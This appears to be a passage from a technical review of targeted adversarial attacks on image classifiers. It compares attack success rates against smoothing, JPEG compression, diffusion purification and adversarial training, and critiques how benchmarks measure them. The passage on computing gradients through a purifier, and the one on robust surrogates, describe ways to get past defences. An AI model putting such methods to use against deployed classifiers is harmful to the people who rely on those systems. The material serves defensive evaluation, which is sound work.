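Single-target generators show the difference between the two groups of victims most clearly. In Fang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-152 as the source model, GAP has a success rate of 83.6% on the fine-tuned mixture network, compared with 80.6% for DGTA-PI. On the two adversarially trained victims, GAP reaches about 5% and DGTA-PI about 31%. CGNC with masked fine-tuning beats DGTA-PI by an average of 4.4 points over all six victims, but by only 2.0 on the two adversarially trained ones.

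### Smoothing and JPEG compression

A defender can also process the image before classifying it. Gaussian smoothing replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which cancels changes that alternate from pixel to pixel. If the weights along a row are ¼, ½ and ¼, and the perturbation changes three adjacent pixels by +16, −16 and +16, the change at the centre becomes 4 − 8 + 4 = 0. If all three changes are +16, the change at the centre stays at +16. Smoothing therefore removes fine noise and leaves broad shapes. Average smoothing uses equal weights, while median smoothing takes the middle value of the neighbourhood, which discards isolated outliers.

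JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $q$:

$$\hat c = q\cdot\text{round}(c/q).$$

With a step of 20, each strength is rounded to the nearest multiple of 20, so 47 becomes 40 and 8 becomes zero. Fine patterns usually get larger steps because people hardly notice their absence, so a faint, fine perturbation should vanish. A lower quality setting means larger steps.

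Fang and colleagues tested both defences on DenseNet-121. The rates are percentages. C-GSP's published rate against an undefended model isn't usable here because it seems to come from DenseNet-201.

| Attack | Surrogate | No defence | Gaussian | Median | Average | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | Inception-v3 | – | 36.6 | 46.9 | 39.9 | 53.4 | 49.4 |
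| CGNC | Inception-v3 | 63.0 | 43.0 | 55.4 | 45.9 | 61.9 | 58.4 |
| C-GSP | ResNet-152 | – | 43.2 | 56.4 | 47.6 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| CGNC | ResNet-152 | 85.7 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 69.3 | 82.9 | 77.4 |

Gaussian smoothing lowers CGNC's success rate by 20 to 21 points, and JPEG compression at quality 70 lowers it by 5 to 8. This is consistent with the recognisable shapes visible in CGNC's perturbations, which are coarser than pixel noise. Fang and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned CGNC did slightly worse than DGTA-PI on an undefended VGG-16, but better once they smoothed or compressed the images.

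Chen and colleagues report that, under Gaussian smoothing, attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 succeed 53.0% of the time with Dual-Flow and 28.3% with CGNC. But Fang and colleagues measured 43.0% for CGNC on the same networks, which would cut Dual-Flow's lead from 25 points to 10. Both groups cite the same smoothing software, so the most likely explanations are a different filter strength or a different copy of CGNC. If Chen and colleagues used a stronger filter, the 25-point lead is the fair comparison.

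### Purification and stronger defences

Purification tries to restore the clean image. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion-based method, deliberately adds noise until it drowns the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and the perturbation together. The noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\;x' + \sqrt{1-a}\;\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $a$ falls as the defender adds more steps. After 150 steps of the usual 1,000-step schedule, $a$ is about 0.79. On the 0–255 scale, a perturbation of 16 has then shrunk to about 14, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 59. The diffusion model has learned what natural pictures look like, so it should rebuild the photograph and not the attacker's pattern.

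The February 2026 benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues includes DiffPure and four other defences. These are an adversarially trained classifier, HGD, NRP and randomised smoothing. HGD and NRP are networks trained to clean perturbed images. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The rates below are percentages for targeted attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16.

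| Attack | VGG-16, no defence | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 80.5 | 0.2 | 86.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Everywhere | 64.2 | 0.2 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CFM | 54.2 | 0.2 | 54.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| TTP | 71.8 | 0.2 | 57.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| M3D | 89.2 | 0.2 | 80.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| AIM | 51.6 | 0.1 | 30.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

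HGD barely reduces the success rate of these attacks, perhaps because it was trained on weaker ones. The other four defences stop nearly all of them. Against the adversarially trained classifier, the highest success rate in the table is 0.2%, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

Fang and colleagues report 28.0% and 26.1% for TTP on the two early adversarially trained networks, while the benchmark reports 0.2% for it on its own adversarially trained network. The surrogates differ, and probably the target classes too, but a gap of this size suggests that the early networks are poor stand-ins for a well-defended classifier. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues include a more strongly defended classifier in their main tests, so it remains unclear how well CGNC and Dual-Flow would do against one.

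The benchmark's results for OPS, an attack that varies the image in many ways, contradict this. OPS reportedly reaches 45.2% on the adversarially trained classifier and 39.1% behind DiffPure, but only 19.7% on an undefended VGG-16. The benchmark's untargeted gradient-based attacks score roughly 40% to 50% on the same adversarially trained classifier, so the targeted table may include untargeted figures by mistake.

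#### Attackers who expect a purifier

A low attack success rate behind a purifier may only mean that the attack did not account for the purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, using a targeted attack with a perturbation budget of 16 and placing eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. A standard iterative attack computed on the classifier alone succeeded every time without a purifier, but on an average of 2.4% of images across the eight purifiers. Even a simple five-pixel averaging filter cut the rate to 3.2%.

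They then computed the gradient through a small diffusion purifier as well as the classifier, averaging over several random runs. The resulting images averaged 80.9% behind the eight purifiers, none of which the attack had used, and 66.0% behind DiffPure. (Both averages leave out the test without a purifier.)

These rates are not comparable with CGNC's or M3D's, because the surrogate and the victim shared one classifier and only the purifier was new. They do show that the benchmark's rates of 0.2% to 2.9% for victims behind DiffPure are not an upper limit. An attacker who knows neither the classifier nor the purifier has a harder task than the attacker in either test.

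Purifiers also cause some misclassifications. Of the images that the ResNet-50 classified correctly before purification, it still got 95.2% right after DiffPure, 89.4% after JPEG compression at quality 20 and 87.0% after the averaging filter.

### Smaller budgets

CGNC's success rate on VGG-16 falls steeply at smaller perturbation budgets, and Fang and colleagues report the same for other victim models. The success rates below are percentages, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate model.

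| Victim | CGNC, 8/255 | CGNC, 12/255 | CGNC, 16/255 | C-GSP, 8/255 | C-GSP, 12/255 | C-GSP, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 63.4 | 15.5 | 32.1 | 45.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 15.0 | 37.4 | 53.4 | 10.4 | 24.0 | 37.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.8 | 73.1 | 85.7 | 31.7 | 56.8 | 64.2 |

On VGG-16, CGNC's lead over C-GSP varies from 6.0 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the perturbation budget, although CGNC succeeds about 1.4 times as often at every budget. A gain in percentage points is therefore hard to interpret without the budget.

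### Transformer victims

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others, whereas a convolutional network builds its features from small neighbourhoods. Fang and colleagues attacked six models that were either transformers or hybrids of the two designs, using ResNet-152, a convolutional network, as the surrogate.

| Victim | C-GSP | CGNC |
|---|---|---|
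| ViT-B/16 | 11.8 | 19.5 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 32.0 | 54.6 |
| Visformer-S | 36.6 | 58.7 |
| DeiT-B | 35.6 | 59.9 |
| LeViT-256 | 37.9 | 57.5 |
| TNT-S | 31.0 | 48.4 |

CGNC fools five of the six victims about as easily as it fools an ordinary Inception-v3. ViT-B/16 is the exception, but its architecture can't be the reason, because DeiT-B has essentially the same architecture and differs mainly in its training. The victim's training seems to matter more here than whether it is a transformer, so one or two victims are too few to show that an attack transfers to transformers in general.

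The benchmark shows a similar spread. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, M3D reaches success rates of 32.5% on ViT, 35.8% on PiT, 60.5% on Swin and 76.4% on Visformer. Visformer, the easiest of the four to attack, combines convolution with attention.

### Other kinds of picture

Fang and colleagues also trained CGNC and C-GSP on either MS-COCO photographs or comics, then perturbed 1,000 pictures from the same collection, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim. Success rates fell with both collections, more so with comics, but CGNC still did much better than C-GSP.

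The attacker in this experiment lacks only ImageNet pictures for training the generator. The surrogate learned from ImageNet, just as the victim did, so it is an overstatement for the paper to call this a realistic case in which the attacker knows nothing about the victim's training data. UnivIntruder, which uses CLIP as its surrogate, comes closer to that case. The experiment also changes the training and test pictures together, so it can't show whether the generator learned worse patterns or the test pictures were harder to attack.

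### What the February 2026 benchmark measured

Wang, Ge and colleagues built their benchmark to avoid the confusion caused by papers testing different victims with different settings. They resize the 1,000 contest images to 224 by 224 pixels, use ResNet-50 as the default surrogate and allow a perturbation budget of 16. Iterative targeted attacks run for 300 steps of size 1.6. The victims are four convolutional networks (including the surrogate), four transformers and the five defences.

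The published average covers all thirteen victim models, so it combines white-box results with results against defences that stop almost every attack. The middle column below averages only the seven unseen, undefended models. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Seven unseen victims | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0 | 6.4 | 11.6 |
| FFT | 97.3 | 9.2 | 13.3 |
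| Logit margin | 56.5 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| Logit | 57.2 | 14.6 | 14.8 |
| CFM | 99.1 | 47.6 | 37.7 |
| AIM | 69.4 | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| TTP | 71.1 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| M3D | 88.5 | 61.9 | 46.8 |

The first five rows are iterative attacks with different objectives. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that changing a network's intermediate features consistently works better than changing its logits, and they count Po+Trip, FFT and CFM as attacks on features. Their figures support this only for CFM. Po+Trip and FFT do worse than the plain logit loss on unseen victims, and Po+Trip works on logits, not features. They also describe the everywhere attack as the best on nearly every victim, although L2T equals or beats it on all thirteen.

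Several of the benchmark's results differ from earlier ones. In *Logit Margin Matters*, temperature calibration gained six points over the logit loss from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, but the benchmark finds no gain. The logit loss has a success rate of only 22.8% on VGG-16 in the benchmark, compared with 62.7% in Zhao and colleagues' tests after the same number of steps. It also fails on 43% of images on the surrogate itself.

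There are at least two possible reasons. First, the benchmark recommends newer ResNet weights, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are somewhat more robust. Second, its default attack uses momentum, whereas Zhao and colleagues added diverse inputs and translation invariance. If the benchmark ran the logit loss without these additions, it tested a weaker version of their attack.

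The benchmark reverses the published ranking of two generators, AIM and TTP. The AIM paper reported a 24-point lead over TTP on six convolutional victims, but in the benchmark TTP leads by 71.8% to 51.6% on VGG-16 and by eight points on average. This strengthens the suspicion that the AIM paper used an undertrained TTP for its comparison. TTP and M3D both succeed slightly more often on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which adds to the suspicion that their generators were trained on a ResNet-50 with different weights.

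The benchmark doesn't include C-GSP, CGNC or Dual-Flow in its generator comparison, so it can't settle how much text conditioning is worth.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also advise evaluators to compare attacks within a category, report how much computation each attack uses, and save the perturbed images as ordinary files before testing them. Saving matters because attacks compute fractional pixel values, which are rounded when the image is saved.

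### Why the usual protocol may be too generous

Wang, Zheng and colleagues object to the common practice of testing untargeted attacks with a budget of 16. A change of that size can damage an image enough to lower any classifier's accuracy, even if the networks share no particular weakness. They found that a plain iterative attack caused errors on 6.2% of images when computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, but on 78.5% when computed on an adversarially trained Swin transformer. The result depends so much on the surrogate that one number can't describe how transferable an attack is.

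They also reject the idea that similar architectures explain transfer, because untargeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 4 transferred poorly in both directions between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one.

Their stricter tests use only images that every network classifies correctly beforehand, so existing mistakes don't count as successes. The tests also use a smaller budget, a chosen target or both. They gave the following rates, in per cent, for targeted attacks from ResNet-50 on ConvNeXt-B (a newer convolutional network), ViT-B and Swin-B.

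| Attack | ResNet-50 itself, 16/255 | Average of three victims, 16/255 | ResNet-50 itself, 4/255 | Average of three victims, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| FAP | 73.0 | 0.1 | 94.0 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 27.0 | 0.6 | 23.4 | 0.0 |
| P2FA | 64.4 | 0.7 | 37.8 | 0.0 |
| AWT | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 100.0 | 11.7 | 95.0 | 0.3 |
| MEF | 61.8 | 1.6 | 27.2 | 0.0 |

At 4/255, OPS succeeded on four of 500 images against ConvNeXt-B, and there were no other successes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues themselves call this test overly strict and don't recommend it as the main one, because it can't rank attacks when almost all of them score zero.

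They infer from the high success rates on the surrogate that the drop comes from poor transfer rather than failed optimisation. This holds for PGD and OPS but not for AWT or BFA, which mostly missed the target even on the surrogate. All seven attacks ran for only 10 steps. Zhao and colleagues had already shown that targeted attacks need far more, and in the 300-step benchmark L2T reaches 84.3% on a Swin transformer. The 11.7% therefore reflects briefly optimised attacks, most of them designed for untargeted use, and is not a limit on targeted transfer to newer networks.

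The objection that an attack succeeds merely by damaging the image applies less to targeted attacks, because blurring or scrambling a picture can easily produce a wrong label but will seldom produce one particular label out of a thousand. The size of the perturbation budget is still a concern. At 16/255, CGNC's perturbations contain faint shapes of the target, so some of its successes may come from a classifier detecting a target that is, in a weak sense, in the picture.

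### Robust models as surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that slightly robust networks make much better surrogates for targeted attacks than ordinary networks do, and Weng and colleagues' results with ResNet-50 support this. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested the same idea with untargeted attacks. They adversarially trained 36 architectures with a small budget of 2, then used ordinary and robust versions of four of the smaller ones as surrogates, with an attack budget of 16. The table gives the victims' average accuracy (%) on 2,000 attacked images, where lower accuracy means better transfer.

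| Surrogate | Robust victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Robust surrogates did better against both kinds of victim, with by far the largest improvement against robust ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on whole parts of an object, such as a bird's head and legs, while ordinary ones rely more on texture that differs from network to network. On this account, perturbations that disturb the shared features transfer between networks. They support this with maps showing which pixels mattered to a few networks, but the maps only illustrate the explanation and don't test it.

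Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) partly disagree in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine untargeted attacks on 181 models, with a budget of 4 for ImageNet. Against defended victims, even their weakest defended surrogate did 1.7 points better on average than the undefended ones. But against undefended victims, undefended surrogates lowered accuracy by 25 points more than the best defended surrogate.

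The perturbation budget may explain the disagreement. Perturbations from robust networks tend to change whole shapes, and may need more than 4 steps per pixel value to work on an ordinary classifier. The strength of the robust training could matter too, since Awad and colleagues used a very mild form. Neither group varied both budget and training strength in one experiment.

Both groups agree about defended victims, which affects how to interpret the near-zero rates in the February benchmark. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that testing with only undefended surrogates can understate an attack's damage by a factor of up to 3.73. The benchmark's attacks on its adversarially trained classifier used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, which is probably the wrong choice for an attacker who expects a robust victim. A generator trained against a robust surrogate might do better, though forcing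 a classifier to output one chosen class is much harder than causing more errors.

### What an evaluation should measure

Comparing two attacks requires more target classes than the usual eight. CGNC's results vary enough between classes that an average over eight has a standard error of nearly 4 points, which 50 random classes would reduce to about 1.6. Each generator also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because a lead of one or two points in a single run might not recur.

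Attacks should be compared using the same surrogate weights, victim models and image size, with similar effort spent on tuning each one. Iterative attacks need enough steps to converge, plus standard additions such as diverse inputs. Copying published baseline figures is risky because C-GSP has two conflicting sets, and generator papers report far lower success rates for the logit attack than Zhao and colleagues found in their tests. Success rates at perturbation limits of 4, 8, 12 and 16 are more informative than a single rate at 16. Results should be listed separately for each victim, and averages should exclude white-box results.

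A defender wants to know the worst a capable attacker could do, so the test should cover the complete system, including any smoothing or purification, and the attacker should know what kind of processing to expect. If the victim is adversarially trained, at least one surrogate should be too. The victims should include a strong adversarially trained classifier and several transformers trained in different ways.

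The defender also has to measure accuracy on clean images, since a filter that stops an attack may cause more mistakes than the attack would. Measuring a very low success rate takes a large sample. If an attack fails on all 1,000 test images, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million attempts.
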